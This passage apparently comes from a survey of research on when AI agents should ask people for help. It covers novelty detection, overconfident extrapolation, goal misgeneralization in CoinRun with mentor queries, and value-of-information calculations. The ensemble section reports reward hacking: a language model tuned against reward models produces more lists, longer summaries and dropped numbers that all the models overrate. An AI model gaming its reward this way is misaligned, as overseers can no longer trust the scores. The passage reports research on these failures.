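They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disturbed run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On tasks the detectors had not trained on, the progress detector scored 0.851, the Mahalanobis method 0.719, and a supervised detector, trained on labelled examples of disturbances, 0.917. When the kind of disturbance was new to the supervised detector, the progress detector did better, scoring 0.960 to its 0.894.

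All the disturbances were noise, colour shifts, blur or occlusion in simulated scenes, so none of them changed what the person wanted. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction but left the scene alone, the probe's reading hardly moved. The robot model also ignored the change, reaching for the original fruit in all ten trials. This detector would therefore not flag a robot that is making good progress toward the wrong fruit. A second probe, trained on swapped instructions and attached to a deeper layer, did respond to the change, but it explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary progress, compared with 95% for the original probe.

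### New wallpaper and a small jar

Novelty and relevance to the reward can occur separately, which gives four cases:

| | What people want is different or unclear | What people want is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | A jar of sourdough starter. The robot should ask, but a small object may not raise an alarm. | New wallpaper. The robot needn't ask, but an alarm is likely. |
| **Familiar** | An ordinary takeaway box with tomorrow's lunch in it. The robot should ask, and no alarm will come. | A crumpled wrapper. The robot needn't ask, and no alarm will come. |

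A detector that scores novelty by how much the pixels change can rank an irrelevant change, such as new wallpaper, above one that matters, such as a new jar. Suppose the wallpaper changes half of the pixels in an image by 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the jar changes 1% of them by 0.5. The average squared change is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for the wallpaper and 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 for the jar. The detector therefore scores the wallpaper as eight times as novel, and any threshold low enough to catch the jar also catches the wallpaper.

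Learned features can reduce the problem if the training homes had many kinds of wall, but they don't remove it. In tests by Römer and colleagues, a detector that measured distance to the nearest cluster of familiar features flagged 76% of the runs that later succeeded.

Benchmarks for these detectors seldom include anything like the jar. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in dividing anomalies into sensory ones, such as noise in the observations, and semantic ones, which change how the environment works, such as wind or altered gravity. The jar is neither. The paper's detector uses only two statistics for each sensor, the average of recent readings and the similarity of the latest reading to those before it. It was about five percentage points more accurate than strong competitors on standard tests and used roughly a 600th of the computation. If two simple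 statistics are enough to detect the anomalies in those tests, the anomalies probably change the readings a lot, which a small object on a counter would not.

The robot has to notice that its reward hypotheses disagree about the takeaway box. Even a perfect novelty detector can't help here.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

An agent could also do without a separate detector and ask whenever its own network has low confidence in an answer. This works only if confidence falls as inputs get further from the training data, but in ordinary networks it often rises. High confidence in answers about inputs far from the training data is called confident extrapolation.

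Imagine a robot that identifies rubbish from one number x, the strength of a sour smell. Everything in its training data had x between 0 and 2. Training has produced a score of 2x − 2 for "rubbish" and 0 for "keep", and the standard conversion to a probability gives

P(rubbish) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2x − 2)))

| Smell x | Score for "rubbish" | P(rubbish) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 8 | 99.97% |
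| 10 | 18 | 99.999998% |

A jar of starter with x = 10 smells five times as strong as anything in training, yet the robot is more confident about it than about any object it has evidence on. This happens because the formula extends the line beyond x = 2, where there was no training data to test it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of deep networks behaves the same way. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A classifier built from these units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

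Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the path eventually enters one region and stays there. Inside it, the score of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls further ahead of each rival l as α grows, and its probability

1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(vₗ − vₖ)·x + aₗ − aₖ))

approaches 1, because every term in the sum shrinks to zero. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, which practically always holds after normal training. Rescaling the final scores doesn't prevent the effect, and neither does letting the classifier reject inputs on the basis of those scores.

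Pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up forever and the theorem does not apply directly to images. Experiments suggest that classifiers can still be overconfident on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs of the same kinds, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on random noise. They also brightened noise images until the classifier was 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the allowed range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the resulting images.

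Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, don't have this fault. When an input is far from all the examples, every class score approaches zero, so the network assigns nearly equal confidence to each class. Hein and colleagues left open the problem of giving deep networks the same property.

### Unfamiliar images that look likely

A density model can also fail to recognize new inputs, although it seems better suited to the job because it learns where the training data lie instead of where to draw a line between classes. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that calculates an exact likelihood for any image, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means likelier. CIFAR-10 photographs held out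 from training scored 3.46 and house numbers scored 2.39, so the model rated digits it had never seen as likelier than the kinds of animals and vehicles it had trained on. Glow trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as likelier than clothing, at 1.83 against 2.96. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

A bell curve shows how this can happen. If a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average log-likelihood it gives to data with mean 0 and variance v is

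constant − v/2

The training data have v = 1 and lose 0.5. Data with v = 0.25 lose only 0.125, so the model gives them a higher likelihood, although it was not trained on data like them. The difference of 0.375 applies to every dimension, so for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 dimensions, it adds up to 1,152. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside of" the photographs. Greying images reduces their variation, and it raised their likelihood. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

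The starter is a smooth grey paste, so such a detector might rate a close-up of it as more normal than the cluttered counters in its training data. Newer systems often fit the density to learned features instead of pixels. The method that scored 69%, which FIPER outperformed, works this way.

### Features that training never needed

Learned features are incomplete because training doesn't teach a network to compute features that its task never needed. If nothing in the training homes depended on whether a paste had bubbles in it, the network may produce the same features for live starter and old batter. Distance, density and RND scores calculated from those features will then be the same for both. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. Afterwards, the cats were virtually blind to lines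 in the other direction.

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis argues that successful image detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. Their main example is a detector that flags an image as novel when a classifier's highest class score is low. A network trained only on dogs and boats will give a cat a low score if the cat activates few dog or boat features, even though the network has no feature for cats.

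Several kinds of evidence support the hypothesis. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from the other four activated about six. In another test, the researchers blurred the main object in each photograph to find which features depended on it. Weaker activation of those features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object will make it look new, and blurring the familiar objects reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing.

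When a familiar object is beside a new one, it supplies the features that the detector expects, so Dietterich and Guyer predict that the detector will miss the new object. In the kitchen, the robot could miss a jar of starter among crumbs and wrappers for this reason. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately, which would also stop wallpaper from dominating the score. But the robot would then depend on its object-finder to recognise the jar as an object.

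Classifiers also tend to mistake new categories for similar known ones with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap." In Dietterich and Guyer's tests with 1,000 known classes, the highest-score detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on an easier set of new classes and 0.73 on a harder one. The starter looks like spoiled food, which is probably common in a kitchen robot's training data.

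### Why the members of an ensemble make the same mistake

If the robot has a second smell classifier, the two may disagree near the data but agree far from it. Suppose the first classifier's score for "rubbish" is 2x − 2 and the second's is 3x − 4. At x = 1, they give probabilities of 50% and 27%. At x = 10, their scores are 18 and 26, so both give a probability of almost 100% that the jar is rubbish. Because both scores rise with x, the classifiers agree there and the robot has no reason to ask.

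Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed shared mistakes of this sort in reward models for language models. They pretrained five networks from different random starting points, then trained each one five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but they diverged on other data, and more so if their pretraining differed. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from 16 candidate replies more than half the time.

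Varying the pretraining produced better ensembles. With the largest reward models, candidate summaries chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the untuned language model's summaries 90% of the time. Those chosen by ensembles that varied only the later training won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by single reward models won 85.3%.

Even the varied ensembles shared some mistakes. About 8% of the replies in the human preference data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones. After Eisenstein and colleagues tuned a language model to score well with the ensemble, about half of its replies were lists. Tuning also doubled the length of summaries in a summarising task. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, and every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes.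 Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The algebra is short. Write each member's score as

rₘ = r* + b + eₘ

where r* is the true reward, b is an error that all members share, and eₘ is the member's own error. Suppose a reply has a true reward of −1, the shared error is 4, and three members have errors of their own of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Their scores are 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9. The members are all wrong by about 4, but a trigger that measures their spread registers only about 0.1. Adding members averages away the individual errors and leaves b as it was. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for language models tuned to an ensemble's average score. As the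 ensemble grows, the tuned model approaches the one that the average reward would produce, including any bias that the members share.

### Remedies and how well they work

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers to be unsure about noise. Their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training, searches near each noise image for the variant that makes the classifier most confident, then trains the classifier to spread its confidence evenly across the classes for that variant. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, average confidence fell from 83% to 10% on noise and from 80% to 26% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on familiar photographs. Average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other everyday things. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the ordinary classifier also accepted 71.5% of the CIFAR-100 images and the retrained one 71.1%. The method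 worked on very strange images but did almost nothing for plausible ones, such as the jar.

Training on more categories helps a detector notice new classes in plausible images. Dietterich and Guyer treated ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as new. Training on the known classes alone gave an AUROC of 0.757. Training on the other 80 classes as well raised it to 0.886, even though the detector's score did not use those classes. This is probably because a network needs more specific features to separate 90 classes than to separate ten. To benefit in the same way, a kitchen robot would have to learn to recognise far more objects than it has to handle.

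Another option is to measure novelty in features that bear on the reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the random network in RND with a layer of a reward model, so that the predictor learns to match features the reward model uses to score replies. They tested the novelty scores by using them to choose among 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The answer with the lowest novelty score was right 79.8% of the time with reward-model features and 72.9% with a random network. The answer the reward model scored highest was right 71.2% of the time. Of these remedies, this one comes closest to detecting reward-relevant novelty, but the novelty score still misses any distinction that the reward model's features don't capture.

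Large networks pretrained on huge, varied datasets might already have the features that a small network lacks. The results from 2025 and 2026 support this only indirectly. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added an autoencoder to a simulated robot's planner so that it avoided actions whose predicted results looked unfamiliar. They compared features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, with those from an older network, ResNet. When the robot pushed loose particles toward a target arrangement, the remaining error was 0.362 with DINOv2 and 0.660 with ResNet. DINOv2 also gave lower error for rope and cloth. But the planner used the same features to predict the results of its actions, so the improvement may have come from better predictions rather than better novelty detection.

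Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiments measure this more directly, because π0.5 contains a large pretrained vision-language model. The Mahalanobis method on its features, scored at each decision instead of over a whole run, reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the tasks it had trained on and 0.859 on new ones. Rich features therefore seem to make blur, noise and occlusion fairly easy to detect. However, the same model did not respond to a change in the fruit it was told to fetch, even though the word was in its input. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that larger reward models, up to three billion parameters, still overrated the replies they scored highest, compared with models that had different pretraining. Three billion parameters is small by 2026 standards, and none of these experiments placed a small, unfamiliar object among familiar ones and tested whether the system detected that people would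 want it handled differently.

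## What happened when agents that had learned the wrong goal could ask for help?

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters, saws and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random spots the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

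Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The reward function was correct, giving 10 points for the coin and 0 for everything else. But in training, "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same score, so both reward hypotheses fitted the evidence. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent doesn't keep track of such hypotheses. It ends up acting on one of them, in this case apparently the one that was easier to learn.

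The agent has one part that picks actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues put in a passable end wall, the agent kept going right, through the wall, all 114 times it reached it.

Designers can't easily predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually counted for more in its own mazes, and that agents chose consistently between objects they had never been trained to choose between.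 For 89.7% of held-out pairs, one score per object was enough to predict which object an agent would pick more often. An agent that pursues the wrong goal this consistently may show little of the hesitation that would trigger a request for help.

### Adding a mentor

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could make up for having learned the wrong goal. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a weak agent on the original levels and an expert agent, the mentor, on levels where the coin had moved. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next move. The weak agent then took over again, but it did not learn from the help.

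Trinh and colleagues ran the experiments on 1,000 random seeds, each generating a different level. A run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 if it didn't, so an average of 7 would mean that it succeeded in 70% of runs. They did not penalize the agent for asking questions. Instead, they plotted the average score against the share of steps on which the agent asked, to show which trigger led to a higher score with the same number of questions.

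Five of the triggers measured how unsure the agent was about its next move:

- the probability of its most likely action;
- the logit of that action, which is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability;
- the probability of the action it picked, since it picks at random according to the probabilities;
- the logit of the action it picked;
- the entropy of all the probabilities.

The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the same measures on the training levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked for help on almost exactly 20% of steps on the levels with moved coins, and the match was just as close at the other percentiles. So moving the coin had not made the agent less sure of its actions overall.

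With each of the five triggers, the weak agent scored higher than it did without help, even when it asked very rarely, and no trigger was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the wall became unfamiliar because there was no coin there and the level didn't end. Asking this late can still work in CoinRun, where the expert can steer the agent back, but it wouldn't help a kitchen robot that asked about a jar of sourdough starter after emptying it.

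Trinh and colleagues then tried two triggers based on what the agent observes. Both used Deep-SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of the training data. One scored the raw image and barely improved on the action-based triggers, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The other scored the agent's features, taken from the second-to-last layer of its network, and did clearly better. With this trigger, the agent asked for help throughout the level, but they found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

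### Asking at random

The comparison that most undermined the triggers was with an agent that ignored its observations and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. This agent significantly outperformed the action-based triggers and roughly matched the observation-based ones.

Random asking probably did well because it spread the questions over the whole level. Suppose an agent asks on 10% of steps, and the stretch where it can still reach the coin lasts ten steps. If it asks at random, the chance that the expert makes at least one move on that stretch is

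1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

If the agent asks for help only at the wall, the help has no chance of leading it to the coin, even though it asks just as often. One move of help elsewhere may not be enough to reach the coin, but it can put the agent on the right ledge.

The earlier improvement over no help shows that the expert is useful, but any way of asking would show that. A trigger has to beat random asking at the same rate to show that it detects when the agent needs help, and none of the seven clearly did.

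### Two policies trained on the test levels

If the expert's help had been equally useful everywhere, a better trigger might not have existed. To find out whether one existed, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two policies directly on the levels with moved coins. At each step, the policy chose between the weak agent's move and the expert's. Designers couldn't do this in practice, because they don't have the deployment situations in advance, but it shows how much a good trigger could achieve. Both policies scored far above every other method. They also outscored the expert playing alone, so the weak agent must have been better at some moves.

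The policies differed only in what they received as input:

| Input to the policy | Steps with an expert move, coin present | Steps with an expert move, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Given the raw image, the policy learned to call the expert only when the coin was there. Given the weak agent's features, it called the expert less often when the coin was there than when it wasn't. Trinh and colleagues watched this second policy's runs and found that it tended to ask for help near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many coins lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy that couldn't locate the coin.

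They conclude that the weak agent's features don't represent the coin, which the network didn't need to recognise to earn full reward in training. If so, a trigger that uses only those features or the resulting action probabilities can't respond to a misplaced coin, whatever its threshold.

### Is the agent really blind to the coin?

The evidence for blindness is indirect. When a policy already does well by asking near ledges, training puts little pressure on it to learn a second cue, even if its input contains one. Trinh and colleagues did not report a more direct test, such as a linear probe like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used to read task progress from a robot model. If such a probe couldn't detect from the features whether a coin was present, the case for blindness would be much stronger.

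Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that the coin influences the agents at least slightly. Their agents missed the coin less often than the researchers calculated they would if it were invisible to them, even when every training level had the coin at the end.

The information may also be lost partway through the network. *Understanding RL Vision* analysed another agent trained on CoinRun with PPO and found a feature that responds to coins in the third of its five convolutional layers. The critic's estimate of success once rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall looked like a coin. A detector that responds to coins beside walls might not respond to one in the middle of a level. But a trigger connected to the middle of the network might detect a signal that is gone by the second-to-last layer, the only one Trinh and colleagues used.

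A related maze agent did represent the object it often ignored. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained on mazes with cheese near the top right corner. In other mazes, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through its network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a place they chose by raising just one of the 32,768 values in that layer.

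The difference may come from training. The maze agent had to find cheese placed anywhere in a five-by-five corner region, whereas the CoinRun agent only had to keep running. If so, the blindness Trinh and colleagues describe results from how little the coin's position varied, and it needn't affect every agent that learns the wrong goal. But an agent can represent an object and still ignore it, as the maze agent did, so a trigger would need to detect both that the object's position was unusual and that it mattered.

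### Asking about the goal

Trinh and colleagues' expert supplied moves without explaining their purpose, so the agent had to ask again on the next level. A single preference query could establish the goal for all levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried a version of this with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. Their agent first trained with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and compared what it saw there with its training data. From this, ACE produced two reward hypotheses, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. The agent can show a person one typical image of success for each, and the person's choice supplies a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent played 50,000 new levels:

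| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses without an answer | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer | 71.7% |

Half of the improvement over the standard agent came from having the second hypothesis, and half from the answer. This supports methods such as DivDis, which train for disagreement so that there is something to ask about. However, the paper doesn't explain how ACE generates its hypotheses, so other researchers can't check whether it would find the right one in a different game. The experiment also had no trigger for asking, because the question came at a fixed point after the agent had explored the new levels.

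Even with the right goal, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Some misses may have been accidents with monsters or lava. Others may have happened because an old goal can survive retraining. When Brown and Young trained agents to seek one object and then another, the agents continued to value features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the second task.

### Nineteen other tasks

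One game and one training algorithm are a narrow basis for judging triggers, so much the same team built a benchmark called YRC-Bench. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare 23 methods in 19 environments: three small grid worlds, eleven video games, and five simulated robot tasks such as stacking blocks. In each environment, a novice trained on one set of tasks faces a different set with an expert available, and a method decides at every step whether the novice or the expert acts.

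This benchmark does charge for help. Each step taken by the expert costs

α × (expert's average reward per step)

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the expert normally earns 10 points in 200 steps, its average is 0.05, and at α = 0.4 each step costs 0.02. Handing over 50 steps then costs one point. At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method across the whole range of α.

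No method performed best in more than three environments. Random asking, with its probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated triggers in several, so its success in CoinRun was not peculiar to that game. In 10 of the 19 environments, policies trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the best practical method. Choosing better thresholds reduced that gap only slightly in most environments, which suggests that comparing one score with one threshold is too crude a rule. In 15 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks also did better with raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities, which matches Trinh and colleagues' finding.

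Results on YRC-Bench differ from those in the moved-coin experiment. Triggers based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments, and in a grid world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, one of them matched the policies trained on the test tasks. The kind of distribution shift probably explains the difference. In YRC-Bench's version of CoinRun, the test levels are harder versions of the training levels, and the benchmark's other games and grids change in similar ways. An agent may well lose confidence when it faces a jump beyond its skill, but it can run past a misplaced coin confidently because it is good at what it is doing. YRC-Bench is therefore better evidence about asking for help with a difficult task than about asking what someone wants.

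### Training that reduces the need to ask

Designers can also prevent some goal misgeneralization by varying the training levels. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of those levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect them anywhere. Both fixes depend on someone realising that the coin's position might change.

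Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, developed an approach that searches for the revealing levels automatically. Ordinary training maximises the average score, which hides rare failures. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner of 99 mazes out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and if training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it will accept that agent. Minimax-regret training looks instead at

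regret = best possible score on a level − agent's score on it

and tries to make the largest regret as small as possible. On the odd maze, the corner-seeking agent has a regret of 1 − 0 = 1. An adversary, a program that chooses training levels with high regret, will keep presenting mazes like that one until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to within a small margin of the best worst-case regret is also within that margin of the best possible score in deployment, whatever mix of the same levels it meets there.

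Practical versions fell short of the theorem but usually helped. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels were revealing, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible score from the best score the agent had achieved so far, which is misleading when good scores are hard to reach by chance. The same method worked when it was given the true best possible score, at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

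When there were no revealing levels, the adversary could succeed only if it could create them by editing existing levels. The method also needs a correct reward on those levels, and Alice's reward function could not have given one for lava. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge both limits. When no level available beforehand reveals the difference between the goals, they suggest asking an expert during deployment, as Trinh and colleagues' agent did.

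## When is a question worth asking?

The triggers that Trinh and colleagues tried in CoinRun measured how unsure the agent was, or how unfamiliar the scene looked. None of them estimated how much better the agent would do with help. The expected value of information (EVOI) is that estimate. Decision theorists developed it in the 1960s for choosing tests and experiments, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives a version for questions about preferences:

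EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here q is the question, r is a possible reply, P(r) is its probability and U(a) is the payoff of action a. E averages the payoff over the reward hypotheses. The first term is the expected payoff of the best action after the reply, averaged over the possible replies. The second is the expected payoff of the best action now. The agent asks the question when the difference exceeds the penalty for asking, in the same units as the payoffs.

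### The jar in numbers

Suppose the kitchen robot is 90% sure that the jar of sourdough starter is rubbish. Discarding rubbish earns 1 point, discarding a treasured starter loses 20, and leaving the jar earns nothing. Discarding it now is worth

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

so the best action without asking is to leave it, for 0. If the owner answers truthfully, the robot discards the jar when it is rubbish and leaves it otherwise, which is worth 0.9 on average. The EVOI is therefore 0.9, and a question that costs 0.25 is worth asking.

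Now suppose the robot is overconfident and puts the probability at 99%. Discarding looks worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79, and knowing the answer looks worth 0.99. The EVOI falls to 0.20, so the robot throws the jar away without asking. If the correct probability was 90%, discarding the jar has an expected payoff of −1.1, whereas asking would have yielded 0.65 after the cost of the question. The error is in the robot's starting probability, so more careful arithmetic would not fix it.

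| Probability of "rubbish" | Best action now | Value now | Value with the answer | EVOI | Ask at a cost of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Leave | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 50% | Leave | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 90% | Leave | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 97% | Discard | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 99% | Discard | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.20 | No |

At 97%, EVOI favours the question that the value-at-risk rule of Brown, Cui and Niekum missed, because it counts the rare loss in full.

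Asking is most valuable when discarding the jar and leaving it have equal expected value. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives the probability that discarding is right at this point as C / (C + B), where C is the loss from acting wrongly and B is the gain from acting rightly. For the jar, it is 20/21, or 95.2%. A robot that is 50% sure is much less certain than one that is 95.2% sure (an entropy of 1 bit against 0.28), yet asking is worth only about half as much to it.

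These figures assume that the robot will act correctly after the reply. *CATWAY* drops that assumption by adding the expected loss from the robot's next decision to the penalty for asking. People seem to weigh questions similarly. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models when people ask for clarification using expected regret, which equals the EVOI of an answer that removes all uncertainty.

### When an answer changes nothing

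Suppose the robot finds a ring that is equally likely to belong to the owner, a guest or a neighbour. It has 1.58 bits of uncertainty about whose ring it is, more than it could ever have about whether the jar is rubbish. But if it can only discard the ring or leave it, it should leave it whoever it belongs to, so the EVOI of asking is zero.

A question can also reduce the robot's uncertainty without being worth asking. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the jar is rubbish, and considers asking whether anyone in the house bakes. It expects a 60% chance of "yes", which would lower the probability of "rubbish" to 30%, and a 40% chance of "no", which would raise it to 80%. Both are below the 95.2% threshold, so the robot would leave the jar whatever the reply. The question's EVOI is therefore zero, even though asking it would reduce the robot's uncertainty from 1 bit to about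 0.82 bits on average.

An agent that asks in order to reduce uncertainty would count that question as worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a version of their assistant that maximised EVOI with one that maximised information gain, using ambiguous factual questions. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the EVOI version reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version peaked at 0.540 after 5.3 questions, and with larger budgets it asked as many as nine without improving. A third version, which asked until its entropy fell below a threshold, scored 0.522. These differences in accuracy are small, and answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. With GPT-5.4-mini, the main advantage of the EVOI version was that it asked fewer questions, while the two uncertainty-based versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many.

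Permission is a separate reason to ask. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a reply can be useful because it changes what the agent is authorized to do, as well as what it believes or how valuable its later actions would be. A robot that is certain a bottle of wine has spoiled may still need the owner's permission to pour it away.

Leaving cost aside, a question cannot lower the expected payoff of an agent that updates correctly and keeps the same options, because it could ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. Language-model assistants don't keep the same options, since they draft new actions after each reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee. If payoffs span a range D and each draft comes within ε of the best action with probability at least 1 − δ, then choosing the best of K drafts loses on average at most

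ε + (D − ε)δᴷ

With D = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, this comes to 0.335 for one draft and 0.052 for five. A reply that raises the value of the best possible action by 0.1 is therefore guaranteed to help an assistant that compares five drafts, but may not help one that writes a single draft.

### Asking a driver to choose between two manoeuvres

Myers and colleagues first train networks on many tasks that differ in what the person wants, which gives the robot its reward hypotheses. The networks estimate Q(a; ω), the long-run reward of action a if the task is ω. The robot's posterior is a distribution over ω.

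The Boltzmann model of how people answer allows for mistakes, which lower the value of a question. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the jar is rubbish and asks the owner to choose between "discard" and "leave", with the accuracy setting β at 1. If the jar is rubbish, the two options differ in value by only 1 point, and under the model the owner says "discard" 73% of the time. If it is treasured, they differ by 20 points, and the owner will almost certainly say "leave". The robot can therefore trust "discard", but it gets that answer only 0.9 × 73% = 66% of the time, and otherwise it leaves the jar. The EVOI is 0.66, compared with 0.9 for a perfect answer.

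The robot computes EVOI with the formula at the start of this section, using Q in place of U. Myers and colleagues correctly describe EVOI in words as the expected improvement in the value of the action the robot takes. But their printed formula and its derivation in the appendix take the maximum separately under each hypothesis and then average, instead of averaging first. For the jar, this gives 0.9 both before and after the robot asks, as if it already knew the answer. The difference is zero for every question, so the experiments presumably used the version in words.

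In principle, the threshold for asking should equal the burden of interrupting the user with a question. Myers and colleagues instead chose a threshold that produced the number of questions they wanted, and did not measure that burden.

Their main test was a simulated car on a crowded highway, where people differ over speed, lanes, acceleration and following distance. When the car comes up behind a slower one, for example, an aggressive driver may want to overtake on the right and a cautious one to slow down, so the car asks which. They compared EVOI with asking at random and with an uncertainty trigger, which fires when the hypotheses give widely varying values for the best action. With simulated drivers, EVOI earned a significantly higher score than either and asked fewer questions. They then had 22 people answer the car's questions online, over five drives with each method:

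| | EVOI | Uncertainty trigger | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for asking at important points (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |
| Rating for driving as the person wanted (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |
| Average difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Questions asked | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |

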